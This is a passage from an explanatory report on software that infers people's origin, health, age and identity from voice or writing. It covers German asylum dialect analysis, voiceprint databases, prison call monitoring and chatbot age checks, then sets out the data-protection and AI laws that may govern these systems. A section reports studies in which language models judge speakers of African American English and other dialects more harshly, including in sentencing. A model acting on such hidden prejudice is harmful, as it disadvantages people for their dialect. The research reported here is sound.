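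Supporters of the bill expect faster and more consistent decisions. Joscha Rasch, of the interior ministry in the state of Hesse, considers training on existing personal data essential for this. Consistency would be a benefit, given how differently the Heidelberg and Suhl offices recorded their DIAS results. But Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas warned that a system trained on past decisions could repeat the mistakes in them. In the first half of 2026, 5,338 people whom BAMF had first refused later received protection, 3,529 through the courts and 1,809 because BAMF changed its decision. Some of the refusals may have been correct when BAMF made them, because the law or the situation in a country can change. But if developers score a system by how often it agrees with past decisions, they will count a correct answer as an error in every case that BAMF wrongly refused.

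The bill also bans "discriminatory algorithms". Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights objected before the committee that the bill leaves open how to measure discrimination and who should check for it (Nicolaus, 2026, *KI in Asylverfahren*). Critics also complain of a lack of evaluation (Reuter, 2026, *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren*). The government promises in its notes to evaluate the systems at least every five years, but the bill does not require it to.

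More than 30 organisations opposing the bill point to a Dutch scandal from the 2010s, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud and made them repay money, in some cases five-figure sums. Its automated risk assessment had used nationality as an indicator. Nicolaus notes that no AI was involved, and the authority did not have to infer anyone's nationality from their speech or writing. The scandal is still relevant because officials reached a false conclusion about fraud partly from a true fact about origin, and making DIAS more accurate would not prevent that kind of mistake.

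### Voiceprints and minority languages in China

Chinese police have been collecting voiceprints for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch, in *China: Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017), traces a national database to 2012 and names the speech-technology company iFlytek as a supplier. Police in Anhui province, one of the trial areas, had collected about 70,000 voiceprints by 2015. iFlytek was also helping to develop a trial system to identify particular people's voices in phone calls. In 2016, officials in Ili prefecture in Xinjiang, home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities, began demanding a voice sample, DNA and fingerprints from people applying for travel documents.

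A voiceprint identifies the speaker, so the main danger to a dissident is a correct match. Mistakes could also harm many people if the police search calls in bulk. Suppose they search a million calls for a man who made ten of them, using a program that finds nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others. The program flags 1,009 calls, of which 1,000 are by other people. The reports do not cover how the police treat people they match by mistake.

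There is less evidence about AI that monitors minority languages. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives funding from Australia's defence department, reported in *The Party's AI* (2025) that Chinese institutions were developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. The report is better evidence of what the institutions want to build than of what the police use every day. The models would mainly help an authority with too few Uyghur speakers to read everything. The important inference would be about the writer's opinions, since writing in Uyghur already suggests that the writer is Uyghur.

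### Calls from American prisons

Prisons in the United States routinely record prisoners' calls, and many also use software to identify the speakers by voice. In *Prisons Across the U.S. Are Quietly Building Databases of Incarcerated People's Voice Prints* (2019), The Intercept reported that New York had taken voiceprints from about 92% of its roughly 50,000 prisoners. The software could also pick out the voices of the people they called, who had never enrolled a voiceprint. Investigators could then search for other calls with the same outside voice.

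Prison officials have a legitimate reason to match voices on prisoners' phone calls. Prisoners sometimes use each other's phone accounts to threaten witnesses, and a correct match can protect the witness. But it can also reveal that a prisoner's sister talks to two other prisoners, which may be innocent and which she had no chance to explain.

A newer system is meant to detect crimes that callers are planning. MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI model trained on prison phone calls now looks for planned crimes in those calls* (2025) that Securus Technologies, a large prison phone company, had trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. The company had been running trials for about a year but would not say where. It said its monitoring in general had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but gave the magazine no example of a crime the new models had uncovered.

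The model analyzes content more than style, and its errors are likely to be hard to correct. A prisoner who says he will "take care of" someone may be threatening violence or promising to pay child support. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of staff time if they listen to the whole call before acting, but it does much more harm if they put the prisoner in isolation first. Published accounts don't show how often either happens.

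### Unmasking anonymous critics

Lermen and colleagues worry that governments will use language models to unmask dissidents. In the best-documented American cases, officials could ask a company for the person's name, so they did not need to analyse anyone's writing.

In March 2017, US Customs and Border Protection ordered Twitter to reveal who ran @ALT_USCIS, an account that criticised the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew its demand the next day. In early 2026, the New York Times reported that the Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas about accounts that criticised or tracked immigration officers. These were administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, and Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of them.

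A subpoena can produce an email address or phone number that the agency can use in court, while inference produces only a probability. Inference would be more useful when the company is abroad, refuses to cooperate or holds no real name. It would also leave less of a trace, because an official can paste a post into a chatbot without having to tell a company, a judge or the writer. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that officials do not do this.

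Police have used writing to identify people. In 1996, the FBI compared the Unabomber's manifesto with old letters and essays by Ted Kaczynski and used the similarities to obtain a search warrant. The identification was correct, but Kaczynski's family had first recognised his ideas and turns of phrase. The investigators were therefore testing one suspect, which is much easier than searching a whole population.

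### Guessing users' ages

Chatbot companies infer users' ages on a very large scale. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use the service, including the general topics they discuss. The estimate therefore depends only partly on the content of conversations.

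If the software classifies a user as probably a minor, ChatGPT restricts sexual and violent role play, depictions of self-harm and some other material. When the result is uncertain, OpenAI applies the stricter settings. An adult can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

OpenAI acknowledged that its age-prediction system would make mistakes but published no error rates at launch. If 10% of a million users were minors, and the software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults and miss 10,000 minors. One in three restricted users would be an adult. For most of these adults the harm would be small, but any who wanted the restrictions lifted would have to give a company a picture of their face or passport. The 10,000 missed minors would have no protection, and most would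 have no reason to appeal.

If the system flagged more people, it would miss fewer teenagers, but more adults would have to prove their age. OpenAI's choice to apply the stricter settings in doubtful cases is sensible if a teenager with an unrestricted chatbot is at much greater risk than an adult with a restricted one. A correct guess can also cause harm. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot about sex or a violent parent may find that it no longer discusses the subject as freely. Whether that protects the teenager depends on what the restricted version does instead.

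Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18 and closes accounts that it concludes belong to minors. In late 2025, it said it was developing software to detect subtle signs in conversations that a user is a minor. An adult who writes like a teenager could then lose their account and everything stored in it.

### Hiring, call centres and insurance

Job interview software provides some of the clearest evidence of bad inferences. For *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann of MIT Technology Review tried two commercial products. Schellmann answered the interview questions by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article. Curious Thing scored her English 6 out of 9. MyInterview transcribed the German as meaningless English and rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist at MyInterview said the software had assessed her personality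 from her intonation.

The test shows that a program can give a respectable score to an answer that no competent interviewer would accept. Here the mistake favoured the applicant, and in a real competition for one job it would have put her ahead of people who had answered properly in English. A single test cannot show how often such scores are wrong, and the products may have changed since.

HireVue, a much larger supplier of interview software, stopped analysing applicants' faces after heavy criticism but continued to assess what they said. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a HireVue interview. She said that Intuit had refused her request for human captioning and that her feedback included advice to "practice active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had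 not used its AI assessment, and the claim that the software played a part in the decision remains unproven. If she is right, she was harmed because her speech and hearing were treated as evidence of how well she communicates.

Call centres have used voice analysis to manage staff. In *A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss* (2019), the New York Times described a program by the company Cogito that analysed calls at the insurer MetLife. It showed workers a speedometer if they talked too fast, a coffee cup if they sounded tired and a heart as a cue to show more empathy. Supervisors could follow the results. MetLife had about 1,500 call-centre staff on the system and said customer satisfaction had risen by 13%.

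The satisfaction figure comes from a company that had chosen to keep using Cogito's product, so it is weak evidence that the program judges emotions correctly. Callers might have been happier simply because workers were reminded to slow down. The consequences for workers also depend on how managers use the results. A coffee cup icon that reminds a worker to sound more energetic is harmless if only the worker sees it, but if managers use it to judge performance, it could damage the career of someone whose depression makes their voice flat.

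Insurers have mostly used voice analysis to try to detect lies. British insurers began using "voice risk analysis" on claimants in the early 2000s, and from 2007 the government tested similar software on people who claimed benefits. It dropped the software in 2010 because the trials had not shown that it worked reliably. Authorities have rarely rejected such a system after a trial.

In 2021 the American insurer Lemonade said on Twitter that its AI picked up "non-verbal cues" of fraud in claimants' videos. After an outcry, it deleted the posts and denied that it judged claims in this way. There is little public evidence that any insurer sets prices or refuses cover because software has detected an illness in a customer's voice. Such a practice would be hard to see from outside, since customers seldom learn exactly why they received a high quote.

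### Advertising from chatbot conversations

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to select advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised not to show them near sensitive subjects or to users it believed to be minors.

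These rules restrict certain subjects, but ordinary subjects can also reveal sensitive facts. A person who never mentions diabetes may ask for low-sugar recipes, shoes for numb feet and a small fridge for travelling. An advertising system can learn that people with these interests buy glucose monitors, even if it never labels anyone as diabetic. An advertisement for a monitor could then reveal the person's illness to a colleague who glances at the screen. This is plausible, but there is little documented evidence that it has happened through a chatbot.

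Patents are even weaker evidence of use, because companies often patent ideas they never build. In 2018, Amazon obtained a patent for a voice assistant that could detect a cough and suggest a recipe for chicken soup. Spotify obtained one in 2021 for recommending music based on a listener's emotional state, sex, age or accent, but told campaigners that it had never used the invention and had no plans to.

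### Judgements that nobody asked for

The inferences described so far were deliberate, but language models can also judge people by their dialect when the user has asked a different question. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), using African American English, a dialect that many, but not all, Black Americans speak.

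Researchers adapted an old method from social psychology in which listeners hear the same person speak in two dialects and rate each recording as if it came from a different speaker. They used about 2,000 tweets in African American English and a version of each in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they then asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to describe a person who says each text.

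For each adjective, the researchers compared how probable the model considered it after the two versions of a tweet, and averaged the result over all *n* pairs:

**association = (1 ÷ n) × sum of log [P(adjective | African American English) ÷ P(adjective | standard English)]**

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more strongly with the dialect. If it gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The adjectives came from earlier studies of Americans' racial stereotypes, so the researchers could compare the models with people. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. When the question mentioned African Americans openly, the stereotypes in the models' answers were much more positive.

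The prejudice carried over into imaginary decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In two further experiments, they decided the fate of a defendant about whom they knew only what he or she had said:

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict the defendant | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a murderer to death | 27.7% | 22.8% |

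The models sentenced speakers of the dialect to death about a fifth more often. No court decides cases like this, and a real case file would contain facts that might outweigh the effect. But someone who uses a model to sort job applications or summarise witness statements would not know that dialect had influenced the result. Training with human feedback did not remove the prejudice, and it could widen the gap between what the models said openly and how they treated the dialect.

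The model responded to a real difference in dialect, but it then inferred intelligence and guilt, and dialect is not evidence of either. A model that recognised the dialect more accurately might therefore do more harm.

Later models still react to dialect, though not always in the same direction. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two of them, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, with 2,219 prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was Black, Singaporean or White. In others, only the wording suggested African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

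Users who said they were Black got more refusals. The models hardly ever refused requests in dialect, and their answers to these were slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia than their answers to requests in standard English. But the answers to dialect requests were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training has made the models cautious about explicit labels and much less cautious about language that suggests them.

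The dialect requests are a weak point in this study. The researchers wrote one for each dialect with help from a language model, and the African American version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The plain request in standard English was much more formal, so the models may have been reacting partly to the casual tone. A casual request in standard English would have helped to separate the effect of tone from that of dialect. The study also did not repeat the questions about jobs and sentencing, so it can't show whether newer models would still give harsher verdicts.

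Other research suggests that the problem did not end with GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues found that models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found more bias when the prompt stated openly that the person spoke a dialect. Haq and Saldías also cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored the standard version higher. Companies that train their models with such scores may therefore be adding to the prejudice. These studies do not establish how the strongest models of late 2026 behave, but repeating the original experiment on them would cost little.

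### What the record supports

The evidence that accurate inferences expose people is good for voiceprints, which police and prison authorities have collected in large numbers to identify speakers. It is much weaker for writing and health. Experiments show that models can identify some anonymous authors, but officials known to have pursued critics mostly relied on subpoenas. There is no comparable record of insurers or employers acting on an illness that software correctly detected from a person's voice.

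There are more documented cases of failed inferences than of correct ones that exposed private information. The failures include the badly reasoned language reports in British asylum cases and the interview program that rated a German encyclopedia article favorably. This record supports the fear that people will believe wrong guesses, but it does not prove that mistakes are the greater danger, because journalists and courts find mistakes more easily than correct guesses used in secret. A rejected asylum seeker knows where he comes from and can challenge a false report, while a job applicant rejected because of a correct guess about her health will probably never learn of it.

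The organisations that use these systems have provided little evidence that the inferences are useful as one indication among several. BAMF has published no figures on whether DIAS improves decisions, Securus gave no example of a crime its new models had uncovered, and MetLife's figure measured customer satisfaction. An authority can test such a claim, as the British benefits trials show, although the result there was negative.

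Evidence about outcomes cannot settle whether inference is wrong in itself, but some of these cases are hard to criticise on any other ground. Even if every voiceprint match were correct, people in Xinjiang would still have had to give the police voice samples in order to travel, and the sister of a prisoner in New York would still be in an investigator's search results because she had answered the phone.

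Almost every case here lacks a count of the people affected. To compare the dangers, researchers would need to know how many people each system assessed, how many decisions it changed and how many of the guesses behind those decisions were right. The German bill would require officials to document each internet search and its result. If it becomes law and BAMF publishes totals, researchers could learn how often doubts about an applicant's dialect led to a search, and how often the search confirmed that the applicant had told the truth.

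## Whether the law covers inferences

People can challenge a guess that software has made about them only if it breaks a rule. They may need to show that the guess is protected data, that nobody was allowed to make it, or that they have a right to contest it. Legislators wrote many of the relevant rules with records, fingerprints and faces in mind, so the rules apply unevenly to guesses about origin and health.

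### Protected data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A company's note that a caller probably has Parkinson's disease would also be personal data, even if the caller is healthy.

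Article 9 gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data. These include data about health or sexual orientation and data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs. An organisation may use them only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court held that information can belong to these categories indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their partners' names for publication online. The Court held that Article 9 covered the names because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from them.

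Two later rulings went further. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that the protection does not depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. A guess about an illness should therefore get the stronger protection even if it is wrong or only probable.

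It is less clear whether the recording used to make the inference gets the same protection. Slurred speech can reveal a stroke, so on a literal reading of the 2022 judgment every voicemail could be health data, and a plumber would need an Article 9 exception to keep customers' messages. Applying Article 9 only once someone analyses a recording for signs of illness would be more workable, but a large archive of calls would then have only ordinary protection until that analysis began.

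Origin has weaker protection than health, because nationality and home region are not on Article 9's list. A program that labels a speaker Kurdish reveals an ethnic origin, which is on the list, but one that places an Arabic speaker in Aleppo rather than Mosul may not. Article 9 also covers biometric data such as voiceprints, but only when an organisation uses them to identify a particular person. That provision does not help a speaker when an office uses the voice only to work out where they come from.

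A draft of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws, leaked in November 2025. It would have narrowed these rules by limiting most special categories to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published later that month, but the proposal would still create an exception for some sensitive data that remain in AI training sets.

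### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Companies that analyse voices have most reason to fear Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because individuals can sue under it. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's note to employers, sets out the main duties. Before a company collects a biometric identifier, it must give written notice, obtain a written release, and publish a policy for keeping and destroying the data. Each negligent violation costs $1,000 and each intentional or reckless one $5,000. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts only once, but a company that negligently took voiceprints from 100,000 people would still owe $100 million.

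The Act excludes writing samples and demographic data from its biometric identifiers. It includes voiceprints but doesn't define them, so courts have had to work out what turns a recording into a voiceprint. The leading case concerns Facebook Messenger. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, had dictated messages, sent audio clips and made calls on the service. She alleges that Meta made a voiceprint from them without her consent. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her.

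In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claim go ahead. She defined a voiceprint as data unique to an individual that *could* identify them, whether or not anybody has used it that way. Delgado had cited a patent application that Facebook filed in 2016 for recognising users by voice, and a 2023 privacy notice saying that Meta may collect voice recordings "which may be used to identify you". Illston considered this enough for the case to continue, but not proof. She dismissed the claims that Meta had profited from the voiceprints and stored them carelessly, but allowed Delgado to amend them.

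In May 2026, Illston refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Delgado had produced evidence that Meta can link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate probable matches. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user has formally enrolled a voice sample, but she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. She found only that the facts are in dispute, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026), so Meta may still win.

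MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that in July the judge refused Meta an immediate appeal because an appeal court had already supplied the test in *Zellmer*. That case concerned numerical summaries of faces, and the court ruled for Meta because the company could not use them to identify people who had no account. A test based on what a company is able to do with data can therefore protect the company as well as make it liable.

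Meta won a similar suit in September 2026. The plaintiff, a California resident who had used Messenger, relied on an anti-hacking law, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found he had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. Delgado had also accepted Meta's terms, including a clause choosing California law, but Illston refused to apply that clause because it would have deprived people in Illinois of a protection that California does not offer. People with much the same complaint about the same service can therefore get opposite results because they live in different states.

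Walmart and Otter.ai face similar claims. *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints* (Robert, 2026) describes a complaint that Walmart uses AI to make a voiceprint of everyone who calls its customer service line. The customers say that a recorded message mentions only "business purposes, including fraud prevention". No court has ruled on these allegations. In August 2026 a judge let claims about biometric voice data proceed against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Transcription software often has to separate speakers to label who said what, so its maker may be creating voiceprints without realizing it.

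People who never chose to use a service may also have a claim. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* describes a woman who had no voice profile with Amazon but had spoken near somebody else's Alexa device. Amazon argued that it had no means of identifying her and that BIPA did not protect people who had no relationship with the company. The court rejected this. Under the test in *Zellmer*, however, Amazon could have a good defence if it really could not identify her.

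Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit over Meta's speech models, notes that Texas's biometric law also covers voiceprints. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, but Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case under it.

These cases all concern identification, but they matter for attribute inference because software that guesses an accent or an illness often calculates numbers that could also identify the speaker. DIAS, for example, classifies dialects using i-vectors, which engineers developed to recognise individual speakers. A private company that used i-vectors on callers in Illinois might therefore need a written release even if it cared only about accents. But the callers would be consenting to the voiceprint, and the guess about their accent would have no protection. If the company deleted the i-vectors and kept only the label "Nigerian,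 about 50", it could argue that the label was demographic data, which BIPA excludes. BIPA also does not apply to state and local government agencies, so it would not restrict a prison that made voiceprints itself.

### Inferred health data in other states

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers inference more directly than any other American law discussed here. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, and explicitly includes health information that a company infers from other data, for instance by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it needs the information to provide something the customer has asked for. It needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the information, and customers can sue companies that violate the act.

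A phone company in Seattle that ran a Parkinson's detector on billing calls would almost certainly need its customers' consent. An employer would not need its employees' consent under this Act, because the Act does not protect people acting as employees. The Act also does not bind government agencies.

Nevada's version also covers inferred data, but only if the company uses it to identify someone's health status. Individuals cannot sue under it. A chatbot company that advertised glucose monitors to people whose questions suggested diabetes, without labelling anyone diabetic, could argue that it never identified anyone's health status. It could make a similar argument in Washington, but a customer there could challenge it in court.

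California treats an inference as personal information if a company makes it to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask for their data are generally entitled to see such inferences. This right is valuable because it can show people guesses about them that they would otherwise never discover. But individuals can sue under this law only over a security breach, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in Delgado's case.

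The Americans with Disabilities Act gives US job applicants some separate protection. It bars employers from requiring a medical examination before making a job offer, and a voice test designed to detect Parkinson's disease would probably count as one. A program that marked an applicant down for a flat, quiet voice without mentioning illness would be harder to challenge as a medical examination, even though it might reject the same person.

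### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits health, nationality, home region, age, sex and disability. The Act also uses the word "race" where the GDPR uses "racial or ethnic origin", so the seller of a program that recognised Kurdish accents could argue that the ban does not apply. The ban exempts the sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

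Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission wrote in its February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its workers' anger. The ban does not cover customers' emotions. The Act also does not treat tiredness as an emotion, so an employer could probably still use a program like MetLife's, which showed a coffee cup to workers who sounded tired.

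The guidelines also rule out using the medical exception for systems that look for burnout or depression at work. If courts agree, an employer in the EU cannot legally screen staff for depression by voice, but neither ban would stop it from screening them for Parkinson's disease. The employer would still need an exception under the GDPR to use health data, and it could hardly rely on consent, since workers may not feel free to refuse.

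| What software infers from a voice | Special category under the GDPR | Banned by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Unclear |
| Nationality or home region | Not in itself | No |
| Political opinions, religion, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Illness | Yes | No, except perhaps depression at work or in education |
| Emotions | Not in themselves | Only at work and in education |
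| Age or sex | No | No |

These bans mostly do not cover writing. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the guidelines, typing rhythm qualifies but the content of a text does not. Writing style falls between the two, because a habit such as using semicolons is arguably a behavioural characteristic. A court could decide that a stylometric profile is biometric data, although the guidelines do not classify it that way. An employer would break the Act by inferring applicants' religion from recordings of their voices, but probably not by inferring it from their cover letters.

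Below the bans, the Act has a list of "high-risk" uses in Annex III, which are lawful if the makers and users meet certain duties. The migration entries cover:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the security, health or irregular-migration risk a person poses;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
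- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, apart from checks of travel documents.

DIAS appears to fit the third entry. Its provider would have to test and document its accuracy, and design it so that officials can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Applicants could ask for an explanation of its role in a decision. BAMF might claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work, since officials read the result before the interview. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and assessing someone's origin from their voice looks a lot like profiling.

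The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they are already using when the duties begin into compliance, unless a system's design changes significantly. BAMF has used DIAS since 2017, so it could run the software for thirteen years before these duties applied.

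### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Companies could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

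The same reasoning should apply to a company that scores recorded job interviews. If employers turn down nearly everyone below a certain score, the company is legally the one making the decision. It then needs an exception to do so, and where the exception is consent or a contract, applicants can demand that a person review the result. The ruling doesn't settle how heavily employers must rely on the score for this to apply. It might or might not apply if an employer rejected 60% of low scorers after reading their applications.

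The ruling would be harder to use against DIAS. The government says that DIAS results do not bind officials, but SCHUFA's score did not bind the bank either, so the argument would depend on how officials use the results in practice. An applicant would need figures on how often officials decide against the software, which the government did not have in 2018.

A February 2025 ruling, C-203/22, strengthens people's right to an explanation when Article 22 does apply. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

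Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can object and ask for human review, but keeps a stricter rule for those that use special categories of data. It has therefore become more important there whether a guess about someone's accent reveals ethnic origin.

### Asylum evidence in court

British judges had to decide how far to trust inferences about origin well before SCHUFA. In *RB (Linguistic evidence)* (2010), an appeal by a woman who said she was Somali, the Upper Tribunal gave "considerable weight" to language reports by the Swedish firm Sprakab. The judges wrote that if a report was clear, well reasoned and certain or nearly certain, a tribunal would need little more to decide whether the applicant was telling the truth.

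The UK Supreme Court corrected this in *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014). MN, a man, and KY, a woman, both said they belonged to a minority clan from Mogadishu. Sprakab concluded that both spoke like people from Kenya. For KY, it relied on an 18-minute telephone recording and concluded "with certainty" that her Somali came from Kenya and not from Somalia. The report's main analyst, identified only by a code, had grown up in Mogadishu, had a law degree and had last been in Somalia in 1990. Sprakab also reported that KY knew little about her home area and that her knowledge sounded rehearsed.

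All five judges found for MN and KY. Sprakab had shown no expertise in the areas the two said they came from, and it was not a language expert's job to say whether someone sounded honest. The Upper Tribunal had also been wrong to treat *RB* as binding instead of examining the reports in front of it. KY won her case outright, and MN's went back to the tribunal.

The Supreme Court did not exclude such reports but suggested limits. Analysts may comment on an applicant's knowledge of a place if they explain how they know it themselves and point to specific mistakes. They should give their evidence that a dialect form belongs to a particular area. The Home Office must give the recording to the applicant's own expert. Analysts may remain anonymous for good reason, such as threats to staff, because the firm is known and the tribunal can obtain their names. The judges suggested that each analyst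 keep the same code throughout and disclose any case in which a court had rejected their conclusions.

The judges also wrote that a tribunal should look at the strength of an expert's reasoning, not the confidence of the conclusion. This was good advice, since confidence did not predict accuracy for any group in Wilson's experiment. But the ruling was about how tribunals should handle the reports, and the judges had little evidence of how often Sprakab was right. They accepted the finding in *RB* that Sprakab's methods were sound, although the tribunal in that case had heard no live evidence from critics. A critique of about 50 Sprakab reports by the linguist Derek Nurse reached the tribunal only after the hearing.

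The judgment seems to have changed practice slowly. The court invited the Upper Tribunal to update its guidance, and the Upper Tribunal (2022) convened a special panel to do so in a later case about a speaker of Swahili. Verified's reports on Syrians, which Matras found badly reasoned, date from 2015 to 2017, after the judgment. Lawyers had better grounds than before for challenging such reports, but the Home Office still relied on them.

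A DIAS report would do badly under the British approach, because its percentages come with no reasoning that a tribunal could examine.

The EU Court of Justice has forbidden the use of psychological tests to infer an asylum seeker's sexual orientation. The Court's *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018) summarises the case, known as *F*. A Nigerian man told the Hungarian authorities in 2015 that he feared persecution because he was gay. They found no contradictions in his account but refused him asylum because a psychologist's report had not confirmed his sexual orientation. The psychologist had used projective personality tests, in which a person, for example, makes drawings or says what they see in inkblots (Ferri, *Assessing Credibility of Asylum Seekers’ Statements on Sexual Orientation*, 2018).

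The Court held that the test was a disproportionate intrusion into the man's private life. His consent did not make it acceptable, because an asylum seeker may expect a refusal to count against him. The Court noted that several governments and the Commission disputed the method's reliability, but left that question to the national courts. It also found the test unnecessary, since trained officials could judge whether his account was consistent and plausible. Authorities may still use expert reports that respect fundamental rights, but may not base a decision on one alone.

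*F* is the closest the EU Court has come to treating an inference as a wrong in itself, but it would probably not stop DIAS. The Court's reasoning about consent applies well to DIAS, because applicants who refuse to describe the picture have just as much to lose. But a dialect is far less intimate than sexual orientation, and people reveal it whenever they speak. BAMF can also argue that it needs the software more than Hungary needed the test, because it often has little other evidence of origin.

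### Why nobody had taken DIAS to court

In June 2026, Juliane Beck assessed in Verfassungsblog whether DIAS complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies because EU law governs asylum procedures. She accepts that BAMF has a clear purpose and a legal basis, in section 16 of the German Asylum Act, but objects on three other Charter requirements.

Article 8 requires authorities to process personal data fairly. Beck doubts that BAMF does so, because she questions the quality of its training data. Article 21 forbids discrimination on grounds that include ethnic origin, language and disability. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries are more likely to get a wrong result. BAMF cannot screen them out in advance, because it uses DIAS when it does not know where someone comes from. BAMF says it usually does not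 use DIAS on people with a stutter or a lisp, but staff may not notice every speech disability.

The discrimination argument would be stronger if BAMF had published DIAS's error rates by region of origin, but it has not. If a court knew, for example, that DIAS wrongly contradicted 40% of honest applicants from the Syrian-Iraqi border and 10% of those from Damascus, it could see which group was at a disadvantage and by how much.

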